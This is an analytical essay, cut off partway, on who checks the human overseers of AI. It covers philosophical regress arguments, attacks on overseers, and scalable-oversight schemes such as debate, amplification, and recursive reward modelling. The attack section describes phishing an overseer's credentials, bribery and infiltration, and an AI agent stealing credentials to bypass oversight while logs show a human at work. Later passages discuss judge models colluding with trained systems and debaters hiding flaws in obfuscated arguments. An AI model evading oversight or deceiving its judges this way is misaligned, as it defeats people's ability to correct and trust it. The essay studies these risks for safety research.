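# Who Audits the Auditors: Where Layered Human Oversight of AI Ends in Trust

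## The question and the layers of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers also make mistakes and sometimes act in bad faith, so organisations add people to oversee them.

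In an invented example, a company's AI system answers patients' questions about their medicines. A rater scores 10,000 of its answers in a year for accuracy and safety. A senior reviewer re-reads one in ten and checks the rater's score. A pharmacologist audits one in twenty of the senior reviewer's decisions. Once a year an outside body audits the pharmacologist's programme and opens one in ten of the audit files. Of the 10,000 answers, the senior reviewer therefore reads 1,000, the pharmacologist reads 50, and the outside body reads 5.

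An accreditation agency might check the outside body, but then somebody has to check the agency. This is the *regress of auditors*, in which every checker seems to need a further checker, without end. The *top layer* is the last person, body or procedure in a chain of checks, with nothing above it to check it. A *meta-audit* is an audit of other auditors' work. The outside body performs one whenever it reviews the pharmacologist's files.

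Real oversight arrangements often look less like a ladder. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight and illustrate them with a hospital. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. In systemic oversight, a system designer watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer reads patient reports and can order the retraining. All three mainly watch the AI system and its use rather than each other, so the regress does not yet arise. It arises once somebody asks whether the radiologist's corrections are any good. Gaube and colleagues leave open how to evaluate and monitor the effectiveness of oversight, and a hospital that appoints someone to evaluate it adds another layer.

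### Guards and guardians

The question is much older than AI. In Juvenal's sixth satire, a Roman poem of the first or second century, friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and have her watched. The speaker answers *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?", and adds that the wife will seduce the guards first. In a longer version of the passage, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards keep quiet about her affairs in exchange for sex. Scholars still dispute which lines Juvenal wrote.

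In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) compared Juvenal's question with a passage Plato wrote about five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates rules that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees because it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Glaucon thought guardians could simply behave properly, whereas Juvenal's speaker thought the guards would be the first people corrupted.

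### Three ways a chain can go

Ancient sceptics found the same structure in arguments. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes", or patterns of challenge, that lead a person to suspend judgement. The three that matter here are endless regress, bare hypothesis and circular reasoning. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that none of the three is enough on its own, because each rules out a reply that the others allow.

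In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, the sceptic responds to a claim by asking for a reason. If no reason comes, the claim is a bare assertion. If the reason is the claim itself, or something that already rests on it, the argument is circular. If the reason is new, the sceptic asks for a reason for that, and the same three possibilities return. Nobody can keep producing new reasons for ever, so the sceptic concludes that no belief has any justification. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after the sceptic whom a later writer credited with these modes of argument, or the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who boasted of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

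The same reasoning applies when the claim is "this person's work is sound" and the reason is "somebody checked it." The chain of checks in the invented company can go on without end, with an agency over the outside body, a ministry over the agency, and so on. It can be circular, for instance if a panel of companies audited by the outside body also reviews that body. Or it can stop at a top layer that everyone accepts unchecked, which was Glaucon's choice.

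In practice, the chain of overseers cannot continue for long. Hurwicz remarked that an infinity of guardians is not usually available, and the files to sample would run out even before the people did. If a fifth layer checked one in ten of the outside body's 5 files, it would have less than one file to read.

It is less clear whether an endless chain would help even in principle. The same encyclopedia's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the analogy of Anne, who needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the line of lenders ends somewhere, the sugar came from the last lender, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar that nobody has lost. Trust in the rater looks much the same if it comes only from trust in the reviewer, which comes only from trust in the pharmacologist, and so on up. The philosopher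 Ricki Bliss replies, about endless chains of dependence generally, that each link is explained by the next, but nothing explains why the chain contains anything at all. On Bliss's view, a manager who asks why this rater should be believed could get an answer. A patient who asks why the whole programme should be believed could not, and the patient's question seems more important.

There are two reasons not to apply the sceptic's conclusion directly to auditing. The first is a standard reply to the trilemma. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs rest on experience and need no support from other beliefs. Many add that these beliefs can support others even though they might be mistaken. The counterpart in auditing is a check that does not depend on another checker's opinion, such as a patient falling ill after following the advice, or a planted item, which is a case with a known answer slipped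 into a reviewer's work. Somebody still has to choose the planted items and record the illness honestly, so such checks reduce the need for trust but do not remove it.

The other reason is that oversight can be partial. Suppose the rater misses 10 per cent of the dangerous answers, and a reviewer who reads everything catches half of those. Only 5 per cent now get through, whether or not anybody has checked the reviewer, so a chain of checks can reduce harm even if nobody checks the last person in it. But to know that the reviewer catches half, the company has to measure the catch rate and then trust whoever measured it. The regress mostly limits what people can *claim to know* about a chain of checks, and has much less effect on what the chain does. That may be reassuring enough for a low-stakes product, but an unverified catch rate is not much to rely on where one missed error could be a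 disaster.

### What one trusts an overseer for

"Trust" in an overseer covers several things. Competence is the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Effort is actually reading the answer. Honesty is reporting what one found. Independence means that nobody with a stake in the result controls the overseer's pay, job or access. Security means that outsiders cannot bribe, threaten or impersonate the overseer, or get an accomplice into the post.

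*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, divides the subject a little differently, using four requirements from earlier work. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does. Self-control is command over one's own actions, which fatigue or a threat can take away. Fitting intentions are the right motives, which bribes or bad working conditions can wear down. Causal power has no match among the five kinds of trust above because it depends on the post rather than the person who holds it. Without the authority to stop a release, even a competent, diligent and honest auditor can only report the harm that follows.

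An added layer usually supplies only some of these things. Adding the pharmacologist fixes a lack of competence, because the pharmacologist knows which medicines interact badly and the rater doesn't. But if the company pays by the file, the pharmacologist has a reason to skim.

A rater who knows that a senior reviewer will re-read a tenth of the scores has a reason to read carefully, but if both learned from the same faulty guideline, they will still agree on the wrong score. A second overseer may even reduce effort. When Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to an AI hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. They described the overseers' roles but did not measure how the overseers behaved.

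Suppose a rater and a reviewer have agreed to hide bad scores. A second reviewer, whom the company picks at random from another office, has no part in the deal and will probably expose it. But if both offices answer to the same head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch date, the honest reviewer's findings may go no further. An outside body is independent of the head of product, but it knows the system less well than the staff do and may see only the files the company hands over. A security rule that two people must approve every changed score will stop a thief with one stolen password, but it won't help if both approvers are bored and approve everything.

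### Attacks on the overseers

Ditz and colleagues ask what happens when somebody deliberately tries to defeat the human overseers of an AI system. Most writing on human oversight is about whether overseers are good enough at the job. The researchers mapped who sends information and orders to whom around an AI system, then checked the map against a standard list of six types of attack on software. On the map, overseers can intervene on the AI system and report to superiors, who have greater authority and send back instructions. An external advisory board issues guidelines but has no powers inside the system.

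Some of the attacks are ordinary computer crime. In the worked example from Ditz and colleagues, a doctor at an eye clinic oversees an AI system that reads retinal scans, and an attacker sends the doctor an email that appears to come from the clinic's IT support. If the doctor gives away the password for remote access, the attacker can act as the overseer, and the system will record every action as the doctor's. They also consider an AI agent that uses its own tools to obtain an overseer's credentials. Such an agent could bypass human oversight completely, and the records would still show a human at work.

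Other attacks target the overseer. A bribe replaces the overseer's motives, while a threat takes away their control over what to do without changing their motives. In either case, an overseer who can edit the logs can also hide the result. In the extreme case, a malicious actor gets hired as an overseer in order to undermine the system's safety.

The countermeasures are less convincing against that last case. Ditz and colleagues list six for general use: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about a system's components, staff training, and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its weaknesses. Training can help an honest overseer recognise a bribe or report a threat, but it would also teach an infiltrator what colleagues look out for. The list, which they call a minimum, does not include vetting before hiring. Red teaming adds another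 group of checkers, who know every weakness they find.

Ditz and colleagues count superiors and the advisory board, as well as front-line overseers, among the possible targets of attacks using stolen or false identities. This matters for the regress because being higher up gives no protection from such attacks. Ditz and colleagues discuss bribery and coercion only for front-line staff, though it is hard to see why. A superior who can instruct every overseer is worth a larger bribe than any one of them, so bribing someone in the added layer may be the cheapest way to compromise the system. The analysis covers an abstract design and doesn't establish how often any of these attacks happen. It leaves to later work the task of estimating how easy each attack would be and how much damage it would do.

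### When the system knows more than the overseer

In the chain so far, somebody can tell good advice about medicines from bad. But some AI systems may do work that is too long, too fast or too difficult for any available person to judge. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system. One method has a second AI system point out flaws in an answer, on the theory that a person can confirm a flaw more easily than find it. Another has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *nested oversight*, people check a modest system until they trust it, then use it to oversee a stronger one, and so on. Ditz and colleagues use the related term "amplified oversight" for AI that reduces complexity to a level human overseers can handle. They warn that the helper may itself become a target. Gaube and colleagues add that people who lean on AI may lose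 the expertise they need to oversee it. Scalable oversight puts machines into the chain of checkers, and each machine raises the same doubts about competence and honesty as a human would. Independence is also harder to judge, because two copies of one model may share a blind spot.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument can establish that a finite chain of checks must either stop or loop, but not how much harm the checks miss. Economic and mathematical models are better suited to studying incentives. They can show which pay, penalties and odds of detection make honest checking worthwhile, provided guards behave as the model assumes. Field experiments measure the actual effect of a change in auditing, but only in one trade and one place.

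Experiments with human and AI judges score each judgement against a known correct answer, so they can't test the hard case for scalable oversight, which is questions that nobody can answer. Tests with planted errors measure how often a reviewer catches errors, but only the kinds that somebody thought to plant. The history of audited industries includes conditions that experiments mostly lack, such as large sums of money and decades in which to form friendships, but it omits frauds that were never discovered. The outside audits of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 come closest to the case in question. However, they are few and recent, and their reports list what the auditors found without showing how much they missed.

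## Does a trusted human at the top make an alignment scheme circular?

An alignment scheme is a procedure meant to make an AI system act as its overseers intend. Most schemes train the system on judgements of its work, and somewhere behind those judgements there is a person. The regress of auditors then becomes an argument against the whole approach:

1. An alignment scheme is sound only if its checks are sound.
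2. A check is sound only if the checker is trustworthy.
3. Only another check can show that a checker is trustworthy.
4. So nobody can show that the top checker is trustworthy, and the scheme has to assume it.

This argument is the sceptic's trilemma applied to overseers rather than beliefs. If it works, a scheme for producing trustworthy AI starts by assuming a trustworthy overseer, and it is hard to see what the scheme achieves.

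The first premise is roughly right if "sound" means that people have good reason to think a scheme works. A scheme with careless checks might still produce a well-behaved system by luck, but anyone deciding whether to release a powerful system needs good reason to think the scheme works.

The second premise is false as it stands, because a checker only has to be reliable at what the check requires. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give an example from the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a champion program is any good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, and the two can play on until the game ends, when the novice counts the score. The novice has to know the rules and count honestly, but nobody has to trust either program, as long as each is playing to win.

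The third premise fails wherever answers are already known, as they are for planted items. For example, researchers can score a judge of mathematical arguments against theorems that already have proofs, without a second judge to vouch for the first. For questions that nobody can answer, they have to infer that a judge who did well on the known ones will also do well on these, an inference that might be wrong but is not circular.

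### Circular or conditional

A scheme is *circular* if it assumes the property it is meant to produce. It is merely *conditional* if it assumes something weaker that somebody can test without relying on the scheme's output.

A company's reasoning is circular if it trains an AI adviser to be honest using an AI judge's verdicts, then believes the judge is honest because the trained adviser found nothing wrong with those verdicts. Suppose instead that a person does the judging, and the scheme relies only on that person being able to tell whether a quoted sentence appears in a document. The company could test that assumption in an afternoon, though the scheme might still fail for other reasons.

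A scheme can also fall in between, if its assumption is weaker than its goal but nobody knows how to test that assumption. Such a scheme isn't circular, but the worry that prompted the charge of circularity still applies.

Whether the scheme is circular also depends on which property it is meant to produce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) counts an agent as aligned when it behaves in accordance with its user's intentions, and sets aside whose preferences it ought to follow. Under that definition, nobody has to certify the user's intentions, because they are the standard. An agent can therefore be well aligned and still dangerous if its user has bad intentions. The user's feedback does need checking, because it may not express those intentions when the work is too hard for the user to follow.

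### Debate

In the debate scheme of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information. The winner gets the reward, so training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees every consideration about the two places, but if both debaters are strong, the line of argument they chose is evidence of how the others would have gone.

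Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual stand-in for "practical", if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such an algorithm can settle the questions in the class NP by judging a single proposed answer, since a short piece of evidence is enough to prove the answer right. If it judges a debate instead, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof treats a debate as a nested claim. Alice is right if she has some opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge's short calculation comes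 out in her favour. Questions in PSPACE are exactly those that have this form.

Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves that add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge checks for primality.

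The theorem assumes optimal play, so neither debater ever overlooks a winning reply, however much computing it would take to find one. It also shows that for every PSPACE problem, debate gives the right answer with some polynomial-time judge, but it doesn't show that a person is such a judge. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

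Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, which an honest and a lying agent took turns revealing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. In these results the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and it did much better when it could change its answer. Because the judge was a program, the experiment tested the debate game but not how well humans judge it.

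The human must judge the last narrow point of disagreement correctly, even when the correct verdict is unwelcome. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggest using several judges, giving more weight to those who do better on independent tests, and training people to judge. They also think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits the result, but they do not know whether people are above it.

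Debate is conditional by the test above. It assumes that a person can settle small questions, and it is meant to produce true answers to questions that no person could settle. Researchers can test the assumption at least partly by running debates on questions where they know the answer and the judge does not.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, instead have a human expert break down a question that is too large to answer alone, such as what the main risks are in a hundred-page design document. The expert asks a copy of the AI system a useful smaller question, reads the answer, thinks of another question, and eventually combines the answers into one. The system then trains on the results, learning to give in a single step the answer that the expert and the copies reached together.

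At first the system answers at random, so the expert is effectively working alone and can answer only simple questions. The system learns to copy those answers. With its help the expert can answer slightly harder questions, the system learns those answers too, and the process repeats. Because expert time is scarce, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data. If everything goes well, the final system behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of the expert.

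This arrangement has the advantage of not needing a trustworthy AI system at the start, but it depends more on the human than debate does. It has no external measure of a good answer, and Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies. If the expert habitually gives too little weight to one kind of risk, that habit becomes part of the objective the system learns, and nothing in the procedure would expose it.

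The scheme therefore assumes that a person can split and recombine questions sensibly, and that many sensible small steps add up to a sensible large answer. Researchers could test the first assumption by giving people questions with known answers. Most of the disagreement is about the second. The paper's experiments test neither assumption. They used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program split the problems instead of a human. The system learned almost as quickly as it did from the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues say these results don't show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks.

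### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues start from an ordinary form of training. A user rates an agent's behaviour, a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and the agent learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly. They state two assumptions on which this depends: that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

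For tasks that the user cannot evaluate alone, the proposal is to repeat the procedure. The user trains a first agent directly. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on harder work, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the task is writing a fantasy novel, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user would rate the novel using those reports. As the chain grows, the user leaves a larger share of the evaluation to earlier agents, once the user trusts them.

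The suspicion of circularity is strongest here, because trust in the fifth agent comes from the fourth and trust in the fourth comes from the third. Leike and colleagues compare the reasoning to mathematical induction, which proves a statement for the first whole number and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Induction isn't circular, because the first case is proved independently. In this scheme, the first case is an agent that the user can evaluate without help. The difficulty is in extending trust from each agent to the next. The user has to divide the evaluation into parts that leave nothing out, because a later agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. The scheme also has to keep each agent's mistakes from growing into larger ones in the next, which Leike and colleagues call an important open question.

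An invented example shows how much depends on whether inherited errors shrink or grow from one agent to the next. Suppose a user starts a chain of agents, and each agent errs on 1 per cent of its tasks by its own fault and also inherits some multiple of its predecessor's error rate. If the multiple is 0.5, the tenth agent errs on about 2 per cent of tasks, and so does the hundredth. If the multiple is 1.2, the tenth errs on about 26 per cent, even though the user is just as trustworthy.

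### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran trials of debate between people and found, in *Debate update* (2020), that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has little to do with the judge's character.

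Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller numbers but never publicly factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it, so it has none. An honest debater can prove with a standard test that factors exist, but cannot say which half of the claim is false without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more troubled by the physics questions in their trials because, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all of them that a judge could not distinguish from honest ones.

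The two situations look almost the same to the judge. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one bad step, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the bad one. In the other 90 per cent of cases the judge sees 100 correct steps, exactly as in an honest argument. The wrong side can therefore win even when the judge is competent, diligent and incorruptible. So the second premise of the circularity argument is incomplete as well as too strong, because even a perfectly trustworthy checker does not guarantee a sound check. The claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one fails here. This failure did not show up in the theorem about PSPACE because the theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with limited debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough resources to verify.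 They expect the same limit to affect amplification.

One solution is to make the debaters write out their entire argument in steps that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the honest side can win such a debate with limited computing. The drawback is how much the debaters must write. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

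Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but change the second debater's job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction of Bob's error right, and the size of the reward depends on how large the error is. At the bottom level, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

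Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and if Alice does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice because she cannot find a flaw in Bob's probabilities either.

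Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator, provided that the prover knows the answers to the subclaims and the argument is *stable*. They also prove that an estimator with only moderately more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average winnings low, even when the argument is obfuscated. The number ρ describes how stable an argument is. If every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

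The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. This is the safer way to fail, but it could exclude much careful reasoning in which every step is necessary. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ at 10 and a depth of 5, that is one millionth, and the smaller it gets, the more computing Bob needs to keep a dishonest prover's reward below it. The bound on Bob's computing also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. Ten subclaims make that factor about a billion, so the guarantee suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

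An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition. The protocol makes debate less dependent on a debater who can find every flaw, but it still treats the human judge's answer in the last round as the truth.

### Judges who are wrong in a pattern

Random mistakes by judges should mostly cancel out over long training, but systematic mistakes do not, because a debater can learn where they are and argue towards them. In an online discussion, Irving separates two questions. The first is whether the full computation that a debate is supposed to shorten would give safe answers, even with small disturbances. That computation would include every argument and counterargument, with human judgements at the end of every branch. The second is whether training by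 debate reaches the same answers with less computation. Prover-estimator debate addresses the second question, but systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe even if debate reproduces its answers.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which comes mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The developer must show that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means being right in all but a small fraction of cases, that this remains true once the agent is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

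The second of those claims includes the assumption about people, that their judgements contain only limited systematic error. Buhl and colleagues would look for evidence of this in trial debates, comparing verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. In other fields, they would at least check whether the judgements look reasonable and avoid familiar biases. They acknowledge that success in mathematics may not carry over, that people may have unidentified biases, and that nobody knows how little error is little enough. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

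*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. The alignment versions mostly justify a finished system at release. The criticism has some force for human judges, because a trial held before release covers only the questions debaters were asking at the time, and better debaters may ask different ones. Buhl and colleagues do plan to keep training the agent during use, but the tests of human judgement they describe are trials rather than continuous measurement.

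Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make debate safe under a weaker assumption. The human may be systematically wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The protocol therefore also lets Bob choose a set of questions, up to the same fraction ε, and rewrite the human's answers to them, so he can place the errors where they most damage Alice's argument. Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

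The phrase "a fraction of questions" is a problem because it doesn't specify which questions. Suppose people are wrong on 1,000 out of a million questions of the kind they normally meet, an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Trained debaters might steer every debate towards those 1,000, and the judge would then be wrong every time. Irving raises this problem and notes that although trained debaters reveal which questions they put to the judge, we still have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of them. It is also unclear whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

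A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with. One reply in the discussion was to have larger teams of better experts spend more time on a sample of questions, and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The first method does test the judge, though the larger team is another layer and its members may share the judge's blind spots. The second shows how much caution is possible before useful progress stops, but not how often the judge is wrong.

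The circularity objection is strongest where a model stands in for the human. Training takes far more verdicts than people can give, so in practice a model that predicts human verdicts does most of the judging. Buhl and colleagues fear that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. They first propose testing the judge model to show that it is incapable of this, but they are unsure that this would work for very capable judges. Failing that, they hope that the measures against scheming elsewhere in the safety case will also work on the judge. But those measures rely on rewards that the judge assigns. The alignment scheme is fully circular if the judge's honesty depends on training that itself depends on the judge's honesty.

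An outside check can break that circle. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that developers show the same debates to a person and to the judge model and measure how closely their verdicts match. They also argued that the judge could be weaker than the debaters, since judging is easier than debating. If the judge is weak enough, and developers choose the debates so that it cannot tell which ones a person will see, the assumption becomes testable again.

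*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents do alignment research and people review it. It suggests that optimisation will remove the mistakes reviewers catch, so the ones that survive will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. A forum version of the paper adds that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. Three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss only 0.1 per cent, but if the checks come from copies of one model with the same blind spot, together they may still miss 10 per cent.

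### Whether a good start stays good

In *Godzilla strategies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI system to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that Tokyo's mayor should refuse even if a clever researcher has an answer to every failure the mayor can think of, because a single surprise would ruin the plan and there will be surprises with two giant monsters.

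Readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, such as data storage systems that use error-correcting codes to detect and repair hardware errors. Wentworth replied that those codes rest on a mature theory of information, and that an equally solid theory of AI would change the situation. Another reader described a more gradual version of the plan, which begins with an ordinary Tokyo policeman and has each policeman help produce a slightly stronger one. Wentworth answered that a hundred levels of recursion would only guarantee that something went wrong.

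Arithmetic can support either side. If each of 100 links has a 99 per cent chance of holding, and the links fail independently, the chain holds about 37 per cent of the time. If every link has two independent overseers, either of whom can save it, the figure rises to 99 per cent. If the two overseers always fail together, it falls back to 37 per cent. Wentworth's analogy is a reason to doubt that anyone knows enough about the overseers to say which figure applies, though it does not show that these schemes are circular. The worry about correlated evidence strengthens that doubt.

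Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of amplification would apply even if every link held. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. If good people each operate one small piece of a vast calculation that none of them understands, their goodness can't influence the result. He imagines assistants who work for one day each, and might learn some algebra by evening, but who together are supposed to invent an advanced technique for training neural networks. If they succeeded, the understanding would belong to the system as a whole, and none of them could tell whether the system was putting the technique to good use.

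In replies that appear alongside the criticism, Christiano concedes that aligned agents can together carry out a misaligned process. But he attributes misalignment to particular kinds of optimisation rather than to the mere fact that a system has many parts. His plan is to build weak agents free of such optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that optimisation, and repeat. The disagreement is then about whether people can break difficult thinking into pieces in this way. Christiano proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and the critic would predict different outcomes.

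Yudkowsky also asks what would keep the process on course. The result of each game corrects a Go program that improves by playing, but a program that only refines its own evaluation of a position will settle on whatever evaluation it tends towards, right or wrong. Amplification has no final score, so it can do no better than the human would with unlimited time to think. Christiano accepts the comparison but is not much troubled by it, expecting that people would eventually converge on good enough answers even if each had only a short time. The process would then correct the errors in a roughly right start. In the invented arithmetic above, this amounts to a bet that the multiple is below 1.

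The bet that people would reach good enough answers in the end is not circular, since it is a much weaker assumption than that a superhuman system is already aligned. But it is only partly testable, because researchers can watch groups of people solve puzzles in relays but can't watch a civilisation of assistants think for a thousand years and then check its answers.

Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* gives a reason to doubt the bet. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or that somebody designed to mislead them. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar problems, and even an AI system that is trying to help could trigger them by accident. A passage quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem* compares the human to a badly designed AI that counts as safe only after "having passed certain tests for a very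 narrow distribution of inputs". Most of those tests come from ordinary life, so a person judging a debate between superhuman systems, or asked to approve unfamiliar changes to society, would face questions well outside that range.

Dai's objection is a more serious problem for these schemes than the formal charge of circularity. Leike and colleagues could take the user's intentions as given because they treated them as a fixed standard. If the overseen system can change what its user wants, it can change the standard it is judged by, and the user's later approval is no longer independent evidence that the system did well. A developer could compare that approval with what the user wanted beforehand, or with the views of people who never dealt with the system, but could not tell from either comparison whether the system had corrupted the user's judgment or the user had sincerely changed their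 mind.

All of this assumes that the judge tries to answer correctly and sometimes fails. The same mathematics also covers a judge who takes bribes, provided that the judge sells no more than the permitted fraction of verdicts. Irving's extra rule already lets an opponent choose where the human goes wrong, so it makes no difference whether the cause is a bias or a bribe. The rule doesn't protect against a judge who sells every verdict that anyone will pay for, and nothing in the protocol gives the judge a reason to refuse bribes.

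## Economic models of guards who can be bribed or can shirk

A debate protocol gives the human judge no reason to refuse a bribe. Economists usually assume a judge who will sell a verdict or skip the work whenever that pays better, then ask what mix of pay, penalties and inspection would make this person work honestly. If such a mix exists, the regress of auditors could end with someone who doesn't have to be trusted.

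### The monitor who keeps what is left over

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered two people lifting cargo into a truck together. The weight of the load doesn't show how hard each of them tried, so each has a reason to slack. A monitor can watch them but may slack too, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the monitor pay the others agreed wages and keep whatever is left over.

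Suppose the crew's work brings in $1,000 a day, wages come to $800, and the monitor keeps the remaining $200. If the monitor dozes and the day's takings fall to $900, the monitor loses $100, half of a normal day's income. The top layer of oversight is then the owner of the business, who loses money by shirking even if nobody catches them.

Alchian and Demsetz's solution depends on the monitor bearing the losses from careless monitoring. In safety work, much of the harm falls on other people. If the owner of the invented company whose AI system answers patients' questions about medicines cancels the pharmacologist's audits, the owner saves a salary and a patient may take the wrong dose. Lawsuits can make the owner pay for some of the harm, but only if somebody traces it to the AI system's answer, and only up to what the company is worth. The solution therefore works well for laziness that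 reduces the company's revenue, but poorly for rare disasters whose damages exceed what the company could ever pay.

### Hurwicz's ways out

Hurwicz was concerned with laws and institutions, where there may be no takings to keep. He distinguished the game a law describes, which contains only legal moves, from the "true game", in which people can also cheat. Enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than some legal move. Economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing if nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Hurwicz denied that this is enough, because the calculation usually compares only legal strategies.

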